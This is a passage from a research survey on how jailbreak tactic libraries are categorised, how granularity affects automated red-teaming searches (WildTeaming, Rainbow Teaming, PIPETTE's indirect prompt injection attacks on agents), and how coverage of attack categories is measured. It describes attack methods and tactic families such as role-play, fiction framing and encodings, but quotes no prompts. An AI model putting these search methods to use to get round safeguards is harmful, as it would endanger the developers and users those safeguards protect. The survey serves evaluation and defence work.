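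An ATT&CK sub-technique's number includes its parent's number, which makes the relationship easy to see, but a sub-technique that moves to another parent needs a new number. CWE numbers don't encode the hierarchy, so an entry can move and keep its number. CWE's approach may suit jailbreaks better, since researchers still disagree about which family many tactics belong to.

A jailbreak library could adopt the following rules from these precedents.

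| Change | What the editors do | What happens to old labels |
|---|---|---|
| New name | Keep the identifier and list the old name as an alias | They remain correct |
| Split | Keep the old entry as a parent and give each part a new identifier | They remain correct but less specific |
| Merger of duplicates | Keep one identifier and point the other to it | A program can convert them |
| Withdrawal | Mark the identifier as retired and never reuse it | Readers can still look them up |

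Both lists also have numbered releases, so a study can identify which release it used. A jailbreak library would need to record the date, exact model and judge for each result as well, because a tactic can stop working while its definition stays the same.

Even with identifiers, someone must decide whether two tactics are the same. Editors do this for CWE and ATT&CK, but it would be hard to do for thousands of clusters. When automatic clustering is rerun with more prompts, definitions can also move between clusters, and cluster 312 in one run may have nothing in common with cluster 312 in the next. A library could give each original definition a permanent identifier and record each set of clusters as a dated grouping of those definitions. Researchers could then change the threshold or the clustering rule and still trace each definition from its old group to its new one.

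## Does a finer library help automated search?

How finely a strategy library is divided also affects how well an automated attack system can search it. Developers use these systems for red-teaming, which is deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A system usually has three language models: an attacker that writes prompts, a target that answers them and a judge that decides whether each answer is harmful. A finer library gives the attacker more combinations to try, but the system learns less about each tactic from the same number of attempts.

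### Variety and evidence

A library of n tactics has n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible combinations of three. WildTeaming's 35 seed tactics give 6,545 combinations, and its 5,688 clusters give about 31 billion. Suppose a system makes 10,000 attempts, each with three tactics chosen at random.

| | 35 tactics | 5,688 tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Possible sets of three | 6,545 | About 31 billion |
| Average uses of each tactic | 857 | 5.3 |
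| Average uses of each pair | 50 | 0.002 |
| Typical chance error in a 20% success rate | 1.4 percentage points | 17 percentage points |

With 35 tactics, the system can measure each one accurately and learn something about which pairs work well together, but with 5,688 it can barely tell a good tactic from a bad one and never tries most pairs.

But a broad category can hide the version that works best. Suppose a fiction category contains ten kinds of story, one of which succeeds 60% of the time and the others 5%, averaging 10.5% overall. If every version in a second category succeeds 15% of the time, a system that records results only by category will come to select the second category more often.

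A system that records each of the ten kinds of story separately could try each one five times, using 50 attempts. The best kind has only a 1% chance of failing all five times, so the system would probably find it. But if all ten kinds had succeeded 10.5% of the time, recording them separately would have gained nothing. Splitting a category helps when success rates within it differ a lot and the system has enough attempts left to use what it has learned.

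One alternative is to test every fine unit. Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) applied each of 912 strategies to the same 125 harmful requests, producing 114,000 prompts. They ranked the strategies by a score based on how closely each prompt matched the original request and how harmful it appeared, so the ranking does not directly measure success against a target. Exhaustive testing also becomes impractical for combinations, since applying all 415,416 pairs of strategies to the same requests would take about 52 million prompts.

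### A grid that decides which differences count

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used broad categories to keep a search varied. Their system stores prompts in a grid with ten categories of risk and ten styles of attack, such as role play and misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The search repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored prompt at random and choose a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts work poorly.
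2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt for the new cell's risk and then for its style.
3. Discard the result if its wording is too close to the original. Otherwise, send it to the target.
4. Have a judge compare the target's answer with its answer to the cell's current prompt, and keep whichever prompt produced the less safe answer.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the stored prompts succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates describe the best prompts found for each cell, so they are a poor guide to the average prompt the system wrote.

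The search did worse when it started afresh each time instead of reusing stored prompts, and also when it rewrote prompts only within their own cells. A prompt that works for one risk and style can therefore be a useful starting point for another. Counting combinations doesn't measure this advantage of having categories.

The grid also determines which differences between prompts the system preserves. If the grid had a single style for all pretence, a story and a persona aimed at the same risk would fall in the same cell, and the system would keep only the stronger one even if both worked. With separate styles, it would keep both.

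More styles would preserve more variety but would need a longer search. A search of 2,000 rounds over 100 cells averages 20 candidates per cell. A grid with ten risks and 5,688 styles would have 56,880 cells, and the same search could fill at most 3.5% of them.

Even in a full grid, some labels may also be wrong. The system files each prompt under the style requested from the rewriting model, without checking the result. Samvelyan and colleagues chose this method partly because a classifier could assign prompts to the wrong cells. But the rewriting model may not follow its instructions, and a prompt filed under misspellings could succeed because of a persona left over from an earlier version.

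*RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt in a cell that meets its standard instead of only the best one, so a story prompt and a persona prompt could share a cell. This preserves variety without adding categories, although several prompts in one cell could be versions of the same tactic.

### Random combinations of mined tactics

*WildTeaming at Scale* tested a much finer library with a simpler search. The system picks several mined tactics at random and has a language model use them to rewrite a harmful request. Two classifiers then remove rewrites that are off topic or no longer harmful.

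The researchers compared this method with PAIR, in which an attacking model revises its own prompts after seeing the target's answers. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests for testing attacks. Against Vicuna 7B, WildTeaming eventually found a successful attack for 93.1% of the requests and PAIR for 94.3%.

WildTeaming did much better when the researchers asked for several different attacks on each request. Let sᵢ be the share of requests for which a method finds at least i distinct successful attacks in 30 attempts. The researchers averaged this for one to five attacks:

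score = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5.

WildTeaming scored 88.1% on Vicuna 7B, and PAIR scored 59.5%. Across the six target models, WildTeaming's lead ranged from 4.6 to 28.6 percentage points. Its attacks on Vicuna contained tactics from 55 clusters, compared with 27 for PAIR.

A third method, AutoDAN, used many tactics but found few distinct attacks. It starts from jailbreaks written by people and evolves their wording. It scored 19.4% on Vicuna, close to the 20% that a method would get if it always found exactly one attack. Yet its attacks contained tactics from 36 clusters, more than PAIR's did. This can happen because a long template can contain many tactics, and a search can reuse that template for every request.

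These results compare whole methods. WildTeaming and PAIR differ in whether they use a library, how they respond to failures and how they filter prompts. The filters explain little of the gap, since in a smaller test on Vicuna, WildTeaming still scored 83.4% without them, compared with 56.1% for PAIR. But the researchers did not run the same random search with only the 35 seed tactics, so they did not test whether thousands of tactics worked better.

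The smaller test also gives some reason to doubt that selecting tactics purely at random is best. WildTeaming scored 86.8% with both filters and one particular seed tactic in every prompt, but 80.5% without that fixed tactic. Knowing which tactic to fix helped more than the filters did.

### Learning which combinations to try

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, from the bank Capital One, describes a system that learns which tactics to choose. The system uses the public WildTeaming dataset of 13,311 tactics mentioned in the first section.

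In the main experiment, the system made 10,000 attempts with one tactic each, which was fewer attempts than there were tactics. It used sentence embeddings to share evidence between similar tactics, because it had too few attempts to learn much from a separate score for each one. If one story frame succeeds, the system raises its estimate for other story frames, including those it has never tried.

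For each attempt, the system draws 500 random pairs of a request and a tactic. It reduces the embedding of each text to ten numbers and passes the 20 numbers for each pair to a small neural network. The network estimates the chance of success, μ, and the uncertainty of that estimate, σ. The system then draws a random score for each pair from a normal distribution,

score ~ N(μ, σ²),

and tries the pair with the highest score. Suppose one pair has an estimate of 0.50 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has an estimate of 0.35 with an uncertainty of 0.20. If these were the only two, the system would try the second about 23% of the time, because it might turn out to be better. As results accumulate, the uncertainty falls and the system explores less.

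The team compared random selection with a cautious version, which explores widely, and an aggressive version, which concentrates sooner on whatever has worked.

| Target | Random | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

Only the aggressive version of the system more than doubled the success rate of random selection, although Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports this result for the system as a whole. The aggressive version's attacks were also less varied. On Mistral 7B, the average similarity between successful attacks rose from 0.271 to 0.336, while the cautious version's attacks were as varied as those from random selection.

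The system also learned faster and succeeded more often when its embedding model had been trained to place similar sentences close together. A fine library may therefore be searchable only if the system can detect which entries are alike. In effect, the network sorts the entries into its own broad groups, while the attacker still uses the detailed descriptions.

### Did the tactics or the requests make the difference?

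The system chose requests as well as tactics, so it could also raise its success rate by asking for things the target was less likely to refuse. The Capital One team found some evidence that it did. The aggressive version concentrated on a narrower range of requests but used about 480 different tactics in every 500 successes on Mistral 7B, almost as many as random selection. The team suggests that its targets had safeguards against certain kinds of request but not necessarily against certain kinds of tactic.

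However, many of those entries could be near-duplicates. The team clustered the successful tactics from the cautious version's attacks on Llama 3 70B and found nine families, including fiction, role-play and obfuscation.

The team also ran a test on HarmBench in which the system could choose only the tactic. It found a successful attack for every request with Mistral 7B and for 93.4% with Llama 3 70B. But it had up to 150 attempts at each request after 10,000 training attempts, and the team did not compare it with random selection from the same library. Random selection might also have succeeded on many requests with that many attempts.

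A further experiment used three tactics per prompt instead of one, which raised the number of possible instructions from about 672 million to about 20 quadrillion. With random selection, successes in 10,000 attempts fell slightly, from 2,521 to 2,503 on Mistral 7B and from 1,830 to 1,771 on Llama 3.3 70B, so having more combinations is not an advantage in itself.

For the aggressive version on Llama 3.3 70B, using three tactics reduced successes from 5,579 to 3,711 but increased the number of different requests among them from 1,900 to 2,725. The network had twice as many input numbers to learn from, which may have slowed it down. The experiment changed how many tactics each prompt combined but kept the library and its granularity the same.

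### Adding attacks without splitting them

A library can grow by splitting its entries or by adding attacks that it did not cover. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of adding attacks. The system starts with four human-designed attacks, including PAIR and a set of handwritten jailbreaks. A language model then searches for recent research papers, proposes further attacks based on them and writes code to implement the attacks. The system tests each new attack on part of HarmBench and revises it if it succeeds less than 30% of the time.

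This process added eight attacks. The system also records how well each attack and combination has worked and uses that record to choose attacks for later requests. On Llama 3.1 70B, the success rate was 0.75 with only the human attacks, 0.78 with only the added ones and 0.82 with both.

The improvement is modest for a library that grew from four attacks to twelve. If this test used the same 240 HarmBench requests as the main experiment, the difference between 0.75 and 0.82 is about 17 requests, and that between 0.78 and 0.82 is about ten. Chance could explain differences of this size, especially the smaller one. The paper also gives two figures for the full library, 0.82 in the table and 0.86 in the text.

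Even a reliable improvement would not show that finer categories help, because the three libraries differ in size, in who designed the attacks and in how good the attacks are. Their entries are also very broad. PAIR is a whole procedure for revising prompts, and a single run could use dozens of WildTeaming's tactics. A finer library would divide PAIR into the tactics it produces, which Zhou, Wu and colleagues did not do.

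### When varied wording conceals a few strategies

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an attack system measures variety at the wrong level. It studies indirect prompt injections, in which text meant to make an AI agent do something the user did not ask for is hidden in material the agent reads while it works, such as an email or a web page.

The team began with two systems, RL-Hammer and PISmith, that train an attacking model by rewarding it for successful attacks. Both also encourage varied text. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of 560 training tasks with Qwen3-4B, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer. But when the team trained defences on each system's successful attacks, PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in three of four comparisons.

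The team suspected that PISmith was reusing a few strategies on more tasks. An attacking model can earn a reward for variety by changing capitalization, rephrasing sentences or adding irrelevant text. Comparing whole texts also gives too much weight to details such as names and account numbers. The similarity threshold that WildTeaming used to count distinct attacks could be misleading in the same way.

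PIPETTE therefore rewards attacks for using unfamiliar strategies. One language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details of the task. The system then uses sparse dictionary learning, the method behind *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, to find 32 primitives in these descriptions. When a new attack succeeds, another language model rates how fully the most relevant primitives explain it. The system converts the rating to a score E between 0 and 1, and the attacker receives the extra reward

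r = s(1 − E),

where s is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A successful attack with a score of 0.25 earns 0.75, while one that the dictionary fully explains earns nothing extra, however original its wording. Failed attacks also earn nothing, so the attacker can't profit from writing nonsense.

The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, adding successful attacks that the old version explained poorly. With a fixed dictionary, the attacker could find one missing strategy and repeat it indefinitely. The system also keeps earlier strategies so that the attacker cannot earn the reward again by returning to them.

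To check whether the search was finding new strategies, the team measured how well each system's attacks explained those in ChatInject, a separate set of attacks. For Qwen3-4B, the score levelled off at about 0.20 with RL-Hammer's attacks and reached about 0.60 with PIPETTE's. PISmith's scores stayed flat or fell after the early stages. The team has not compared the language model's ratings with human judgements, so these scores alone are not strong evidence.

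Tests of the resulting defences provide evidence that doesn't depend on those ratings. The team trained two models in two ways, by having them imitate correct actions and by rewarding them for completing the user's task without obeying the injection. The table gives the success rate of the most effective of three unseen attacks.

| Source of training attacks | Qwen3-4B, rewards | Qwen3-4B, imitation | Llama 3.1 8B, rewards | Llama 3.1 8B, imitation |
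|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 27.5% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 47.5% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| PIPETTE | 20.0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PIPETTE's attacks produced the strongest defence in all four cases. Each test used only 40 tasks, so one task changes a result by 2.5 percentage points.

It is less clear that the strategy reward caused the improvement. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, with 8,299 for Qwen3-4B compared with 7,132 for PISmith and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. It trained on 12 tasks per step, compared with four for the other systems. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE could train on each task about five times on average, compared with fewer than two times for the others. Training on more tasks might itself have led to more varied attacks.

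The paper's ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time, cover only the defence. All three versions trained Qwen3-4B on the same PIPETTE attacks.

| Defence training | Success of ChatInject attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 61.86% |
| Reward for the final outcome | 3.57% | 59.79% |
| Plus training to check for injected instructions | 2.38% | 60.82% |
| Plus feedback on individual words | 1.43% | 64.95% |

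The two additions improved both measures, but they are unrelated to how finely PIPETTE divides strategies. To test the effect of that division, the team would have to remove only the strategy reward.

He and colleagues chose 32 primitives from the options of 16, 32 and 64, but they give no results for the other two sizes. This is the closest they come to testing granularity. If the primitives were very broad, the rating model might rate every attack as familiar, and the attacker would have no incentive to look further. If they were very narrow, small rewordings might count as new strategies, and the reward would repeat the problem it was meant to solve.

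### An experiment on granularity alone

None of these studies varies granularity while keeping the models, the material and the number of attempts fixed. Comparing results across studies doesn't isolate the effect of granularity either, because their tests differ too much. For example, Rainbow Teaming's success rate was at least 90% against every model in its main experiments but 18% against Llama 3.1 70B in AutoRedTeamer's comparison. The main experiments counted unsafe answers to prompts that Rainbow Teaming had selected, while AutoRedTeamer's comparison required answers to specific HarmBench requests.

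A direct test could merge WildTeaming's 5,688 clusters into 500 groups, and those into 35. The attacker would receive the same detailed descriptions in every condition. With 35 groups, the system would learn which group to favour and pick one of its descriptions at random. With 5,688 clusters, it would learn about each one separately. Any difference in success would come from how finely the system recorded its results.

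A second test could give the attacker only a general description of each broad group, to measure whether detailed descriptions help the attacker write better prompts. This is another possible advantage of a fine library. Both tests should include groups assembled at random. If these worked as well as groups of similar tactics, the number of groups would matter more than the similarity of the tactics within them.

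Researchers would have to measure variety the same way in every condition, because a system that uses 5,688 labels can report more distinct tactics than one that uses 35 even when both write the same prompts. They should also compare results after, say, 500, 10,000 and 100,000 attempts. Broad groups would probably do better at first because the system can learn about them quickly, but fine ones could overtake them later if the versions within each broad group differ enough.

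## What does it mean to say that an evaluation covers the known tactics?

The choice of categories affects claims about how thorough a test was, as well as the search for attacks. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red-teaming, describes the main aim of red-teaming in practice as "coverage", meaning a comprehensive view of the harm a system could do. As a number, coverage is the share described in the first section,

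coverage = categories filled / categories in the scheme,

where a test fills a category if at least one of its attacks belongs there. Some teams count only categories in which they found a weakness. For example, the coverage score in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) is the number of threat categories, out of six, that a search has activated. With so few categories, a search could get full marks and still miss most of the ways to attack within each one.

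### How splitting a category changes coverage

Suppose a scheme has five categories and a test includes attacks from three of them, so the test's coverage is 60%. An editor then splits one of the covered categories into three narrower ones. The attacks haven't changed, but the test's coverage now depends on how many of the three new categories they fill.

| Narrow categories the test fills | New coverage |
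|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3/7 = 43% |
| 2 of 3 | 4/7 = 57% |
| 3 of 3 | 5/7 = 71% |

If an editor splits a filled category into m parts and the test fills j of them, coverage rises only when (j − 1)/(m − 1) is greater than the old coverage. Splitting an empty category lowers coverage unless coverage was already zero. A team could therefore improve its coverage without running a new attack, by subdividing the areas it tested best and leaving the others broad.

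When one scheme subdivides the categories of another, a test that includes an attack from every narrow category also covers every broad one, but the reverse is not true. For example, a test with one attack from each of five broad categories covers 100% of the broad scheme but only 10% of a finer scheme with 50 categories.

### What the MLCommons benchmark covers

Maple and colleagues implemented twelve attacks for version 1.0 of the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark, including at least one from each of the taxonomy's eight categories. They left one attack out of the results because the automated judge could not handle it properly. It was the only attack in the category for content framing and deception, so the results cover eleven attacks in seven categories.

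| Level of the taxonomy | Filled by the twelve attacks | Filled by the eleven with results |
|---|---|---|
| 4 families | 4 (100%) | 4 (100%) |
| 8 categories | 8 (100%) | 7 (88%) |
| 17 leaves | 8 to 12 (47% to 71%) | 7 to 11 (41% to 65%) |

The figures for leaves are ranges because several attacks may share a leaf, and MLCommons doesn't disclose which attacks it used. It keeps them secret so that developers can't train their models to pass the test. Authorized reviewers can examine the attacks, but other readers can't check which leaves are covered. Maple and colleagues claim coverage only at the category level and say that later versions will add more leaves.

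The missing category is important because it would include the story in the running example, and because some form of pretence was the most common approach in two of the expert catalogues. The benchmark reports results for role-play, but a model that refuses to play a character might still comply with a request framed as fiction.

A filled category may contain only one attack. When eleven attacks fill seven categories, at least three of the categories have only one attack each. The result for such a category is the result for that one attack, and it may be a poor guide to the other attacks that belong there.

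Coverage of hazards is separate from coverage of tactics. The benchmark tests eleven of the twelve hazards in MLCommons's general safety standard. It omits specialized advice, where the standard asks only for a disclaimer, because someone using a jailbreak has already decided to ignore disclaimers. The published results combine all attacks for each hazard and all hazards for each category of attack, so a reader can't tell whether role-play, for example, worked better for weapons than for privacy.

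### What the results say about each category

Across all models and hazards, the share of unsafe answers rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. For the three models with at most 31 billion parameters, the mean increase was about 21 points. If the overall figure weights all eight models equally, the mean increase for the other five must have been close to zero.

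Wrappers and schemas drew unsafe answers 32.8% of the time, slightly less often than role-play and templates (35.7%). Encoding tricks, direct overrides and the two perturbation categories each stayed below 15%. Maple and colleagues suggest that framing a request as legitimate or placing it in a structured container works better than changing the surface of the text. They add that some models may have failed to decode the encoded requests, in which case a low rate would not show that their safety training had worked.

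The automated judge makes these rates difficult to interpret. Against human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. If p is the true share of unsafe answers, the judge should report a share of

q = (1 − 0.164)p + 0.379(1 − p).

Even if every answer were safe, q would be 37.9%, higher than the reported rate for any of these categories. Solving for p with the overall rate of 18.65% gives −42%, which is impossible. The judge must therefore have raised false alarms less often in the benchmark than on the human-labelled answers.

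That could easily happen, because the two sets of answers differed. The labelled set had 859 answers, produced with 15 requests, ten attacks and twelve models. It may have had more borderline cases, and the benchmark more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But the difference also means that nobody knows the judge's error rates for the published results. The labelled set left out two of the twelve attacks, so at least one of the eleven attacks with results had no human check of this kind.

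Maple and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. They rely more on comparisons between models, since an error that affects all models equally should largely cancel out. The error may not cancel out in comparisons between categories of attack. If the judge flags harmless stories more often than harmless answers to encoded requests, role-play will look more effective than it is. This bias probably doesn't explain all of the gap of about 20 points between the top two categories and the four lower ones. The differences among those four are too small to support a ranking.

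The results therefore support the narrow claim that, on these eight models, the role-play and wrapper attacks MLCommons chose were more successful than its encodings, overrides and perturbations. They don't show how any one model handles a given category, because MLCommons withholds those figures until it can publish them with margins of error.

### Variants within a category

Testers can also fill a category with an unrepresentative version of an attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes two measures to show how much a single version leaves out. The first, variant sensitivity, compares the best version with the average one:

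sensitivity = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate.

The second, union coverage, is the share of requests on which at least one version succeeds. Suppose a tester tries three personas on ten requests. The first succeeds on requests 1 to 4, the second on 5 and 6, and the third on 1, 2 and 7. The best success rate is 40% and the mean is 30%, so the sensitivity is 0.25. At least one persona succeeds on seven of the ten requests, so union coverage is 70%.

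A benchmark that reported only the best persona's success rate would give 40%, although an attacker who tried all three could succeed on 70% of the requests. MLCommons chose the settings that did best in its trials, so its figures are closer to the best rate than to the mean, and they don't show the union. Union coverage counts the requests on which at least one attack succeeds, so it differs from the coverage of a taxonomy, which counts the categories that somebody has tested.

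### How evenly a test uses the categories

A category with one attack adds as much to the share of filled categories as a category with a thousand. *STAR* (2024), a method for organizing human red-teaming, aims for coverage that is even as well as comprehensive. When testers can attack however they like, they tend to return to familiar weaknesses, which produces many similar attacks in some areas and none in others.

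A common measure of evenness is Shannon entropy. If a share pᵢ of the attacks falls in category i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

and 2 to the power H gives the effective number of categories. This is the number of equally used categories that would have the same entropy. If a test uses four tactics equally, H is 2 and the effective number is 4. If one tactic accounts for 85% of the attacks and the other three for 5% each, H is about 0.85 and the effective number is 1.8. The test fills four categories in both cases.

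*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare two ways of training an attacker. In the paper's system, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender, so the defence changes as the attacks improve. In the comparison system, the attacker trains against a fixed defender.

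The team sampled about 250 attacks from each system late in training, using the same starting requests. GPT-4o then compared each attack with its starting request and chose which of WildTeaming's 35 seed tactics was dominant in the attack.

| | Self-RedTeam | Attacker with a fixed defender |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.20 | 0.90 |
| Effective number of tactics | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Share of the most common tactic | 29.8% | 86.3% |

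The attacker with a fixed defender had mostly learned to embed the request in a detailed narrative. Self-RedTeam used that tactic in 27.6% of its attacks, softened the request in 29.8%, and only implied the harm in 24.4%.

Counting filled categories would have hidden this difference. Five tactics account for all but about two (0.8%) of Self-RedTeam's attacks, so it used at most seven of the 35 tactics. The other attacker must have used at least seven, because with fewer its entropy would have been below 0.90. Its coverage was therefore 20% or more, at least as high as Self-RedTeam's, even though it used one tactic for most of its attacks.

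### What splitting does to the effective number

The effective number also depends on how the scheme divides attacks into categories. Splitting a category that holds a share p of the attacks into m equally used parts adds p log₂ m to the entropy, which multiplies the effective number by mᵖ. Splitting a large category therefore raises the effective number much more than splitting a small one.

The narrative tactic is one of the broadest of the 35 seeds. If an editor divided it into five kinds of narrative, and both attackers used all five equally, the effective number would rise from 4.6 to 7.2 for Self-RedTeam and from 1.9 to 7.5 for the other attacker, which would then look slightly more varied than Self-RedTeam. If the editor instead merged softened requests, implied harm and coded language into one category for disguising meaning, Self-RedTeam's effective number would fall from 4.6 to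 about 2.6.

The reversal is unlikely with these attacks, because other evidence suggests the narratives were repetitive. Liu and colleagues found that the attacker with a fixed defender kept returning to a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when it started from different requests. Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse by a measure based on sentence embeddings. The conclusion that self-play produced more varied attacks is therefore better supported than the figures of 4.6 and 1.9.

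Other measures of variety have similar problems. *ASPIRE* (2026), a system that attacks AI agents, reports two of them for the weaknesses it finds. One is the Gini–Simpson index, the probability that two findings picked at random belong to different categories. For the tactics in the Self-RedTeam comparison, it would be about 76% for self-play and 25% for the fixed defender. The other is normalized entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 and is usually the entropy divided by its highest possible value, log₂ K for K categories. Self-RedTeam's normalized entropy would be 0.43 with 35 categories. It would fall to 0.36 if the scheme grew to 70 categories by splitting only tactics that Self-RedTeam never used, while the effective number would stay at 4.6.

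All these measures treat two categories as completely different or exactly the same. The *AI Security Leaderboard* allows for partial overlap by comparing the primitives in each jailbreak. It first removes any primitive that all the jailbreaks share. The similarity of two jailbreaks is then the number of remaining primitives they have in common, divided by the number that appear in either. The effective number of jailbreaks is

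N = (Σ wᵥ)² / Σ wᵤwᵥρᵤᵥ,

where ρᵤᵥ is the similarity of jailbreaks u and v, wᵥ is the weight of jailbreak v, and failed jailbreaks have no weight.

Suppose three jailbreaks succeed and have equal weight. One combines a persona with an encoding, another combines a persona with a dictated opening, and the third uses only a story. The first two use three primitives between them and share one, so their similarity is 1/3 and the effective number is 9 / (3 + 2/3) ≈ 2.5. But if the list of primitives separates doctor personas from lawyer personas, and the first jailbreak uses a doctor and the second a lawyer, their similarity drops to zero and the effective number rises to 3. The measure handles combinations better than entropy does, but it still depends on how finely the primitives are divided.

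### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Coverage compares a test with the categories already on a list, so it doesn't measure how much the list has missed. Statisticians have studied how to estimate what is missing from lists of animal species and vocabulary. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the example of Shakespeare, whose known works contain 31,534 different words, 14,376 of which appear only once. Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted used such counts to estimate how many more words he knew. If many words appear only once, there are probably others he knew but happened not to use in those works.

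The Good–Turing estimate approximates the missing mass, the probability that the next observation will belong to a category not yet in the sample. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the estimate as the fraction of observations that appear exactly once in the sample. If testers label 200 prompts with one tactic each, and 12 tactics occur only once, the estimate is 12/200 = 6%.

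This estimate also depends on how finely the prompts are divided. It approaches 100% if every differently worded prompt is its own category, because nearly all categories then occur only once. It can fall to zero if the prompts are grouped into a few broad families, because every family may then occur more than once.

Small samples give imprecise estimates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, for N independent observations, the estimate is within

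1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the true missing mass with a probability of at least 1 − γ. With 95% confidence, the margin is 32 percentage points for 250 observations, about the size of each Self-RedTeam sample, and 5 points for 10,000. The actual error will often be smaller, but the guarantee can't rule out a large one.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) applies the same estimate to software, to find the chance that a user will meet an undiscovered bug. In simulations, the average estimate was never below the true chance. The simulations were necessary because real bug archives record that somebody reported a bug, but not how many users met it. Most catalogues of jailbreak techniques also lack the counts that the estimate needs, because they list each technique once, however often people use it.

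The closest published use in AI testing is *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), which covers failures in general. It gives a procedure for deciding when to stop testing a system, based on a bound on the missing mass, the total probability of all unseen failures. Some related work bounds only the probability of the single most likely unseen failure, which can be much lower. For example, a hundred unseen failures with a probability of 0.1% each add up to 10%. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related method to estimate how many theorems a language model can state but has not yet stated. Red-teamers do not yet seem to have applied these estimates to jailbreak tactics.

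Missing-mass estimates call for caution partly because attackers do not choose tactics at random. Suppose the missing mass is 1% in a collection of ordinary users' prompts. An attacker who knows that a developer has blocked the common tactics will look for rare ones, so the chance of meeting a new tactic may be much higher than 1%. *STAR* points out that red-teamers tend to attack in familiar ways, so their attacks are not a random sample either.

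### Two samples of the same tactics

Capture–recapture estimates the number of unseen categories instead of their probability. Suppose one team finds 20 tactics and another finds 15, with ten in common. The second team found half of the first team's tactics. If it also found half of all the tactics that exist, its 15 imply a total of 30. In general,

total ≈ (number in sample 1 × number in sample 2) / number in both.

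Software testers have used the same reasoning. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version in which reviewers look for weaknesses in a program and leave them unfixed, then a second team tries to find them. It notes that the result may have little value if developers are changing the program quickly. Jailbreak testers face the same difficulty because developers update their models and users keep inventing tactics.

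The cluster counts in *WildTeaming at Scale* can illustrate the calculation. Its two collections of conversations had 2,526 and 3,903 clusters, with about 741 apparently in both, so the estimated total is

2,526 × 3,903 / 741 ≈ 13,300.

On this estimate, the 5,688 known clusters would be about 43% of the total. But the calculation relies on several assumptions that are probably false. Some would make the estimate too high and others too low.

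| Assumption | Why it probably fails | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Every tactic is equally easy to find | Common tactics are likely to appear in both collections | Too low |
| The two samples are independent | The same filters, seed tactics and labelling model produced both | Too low |
| The samples come from one population | The two services had different users | Too high |
| Every match is found | The clustering may give one tactic several clusters | Too high |
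| Pooling leaves the clusters unchanged | Clusters can merge or split when the data are combined | Unclear |

Errors in matching can have an especially large effect on the estimate. If the clustering missed another 741 matches, the number in common would be 1,482 and the estimate would fall by half, to about 6,650. The estimate also counts clusters, not tactics, so like the figure of 5,688, it depends on the similarity threshold.

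Many categories can be unseen even when the missing mass is low. WildTeaming's clusters came from 105,438 tactic mentions. Even if nearly all the 5,688 clusters had only one mention, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass could not exceed 5,688/105,438 = 5.4%. So more than half of the clusters might be unseen, while at most about one mention in 20 would involve a new one. Which figure matters depends on whether a developer is worried about typical users or about an attacker looking for something rare.

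### Comparing counts from samples of different sizes

*WildTeaming at Scale* also counts clusters in prompts from other sources and concludes that users' own prompts contain the richest set of tactics. Its samples differ so much in size that the counts alone can't support this conclusion.

| Source | Prompts | Mentions of tactics | Clusters | Clusters per 100 mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chat collections | 16,854 | 105,438 | 5,688 | 5.4 |
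| Jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues | 666 | 4,378 | 510 | 11.6 |
| TrustLLM templates | 1,400 | 4,531 | 280 | 6.2 |
| PAIR attacks | 400 | 1,854 | 162 | 8.7 |
| TAP attacks | 398 | 1,861 | 149 | 8.0 |

The chat collections have the most clusters but also by far the most mentions. Dividing by the number of mentions puts them last, but that isn't a fair comparison either, because new categories become rarer as a sample grows. *The Statistical Compass* gives a formula for the simplest case. If K categories are equally common, the expected number seen in n observations is

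K(1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ).

With 1,000 categories, a sample of 1,000 observations should contain about 632 of them, and a sample of 10,000 should contain nearly all. The larger sample has more categories in total but far fewer per 100 observations (10, compared with 63), even though both samples come from the same source.

A fair comparison would draw the same number of mentions at random from each source, count the clusters, and average the result over many draws. The published totals aren't enough to do this. They imply only that 4,378 mentions drawn from the chat collections would contain at least 236 clusters on average. The actual average could be below or well above the 510 in Shen's jailbreaks.

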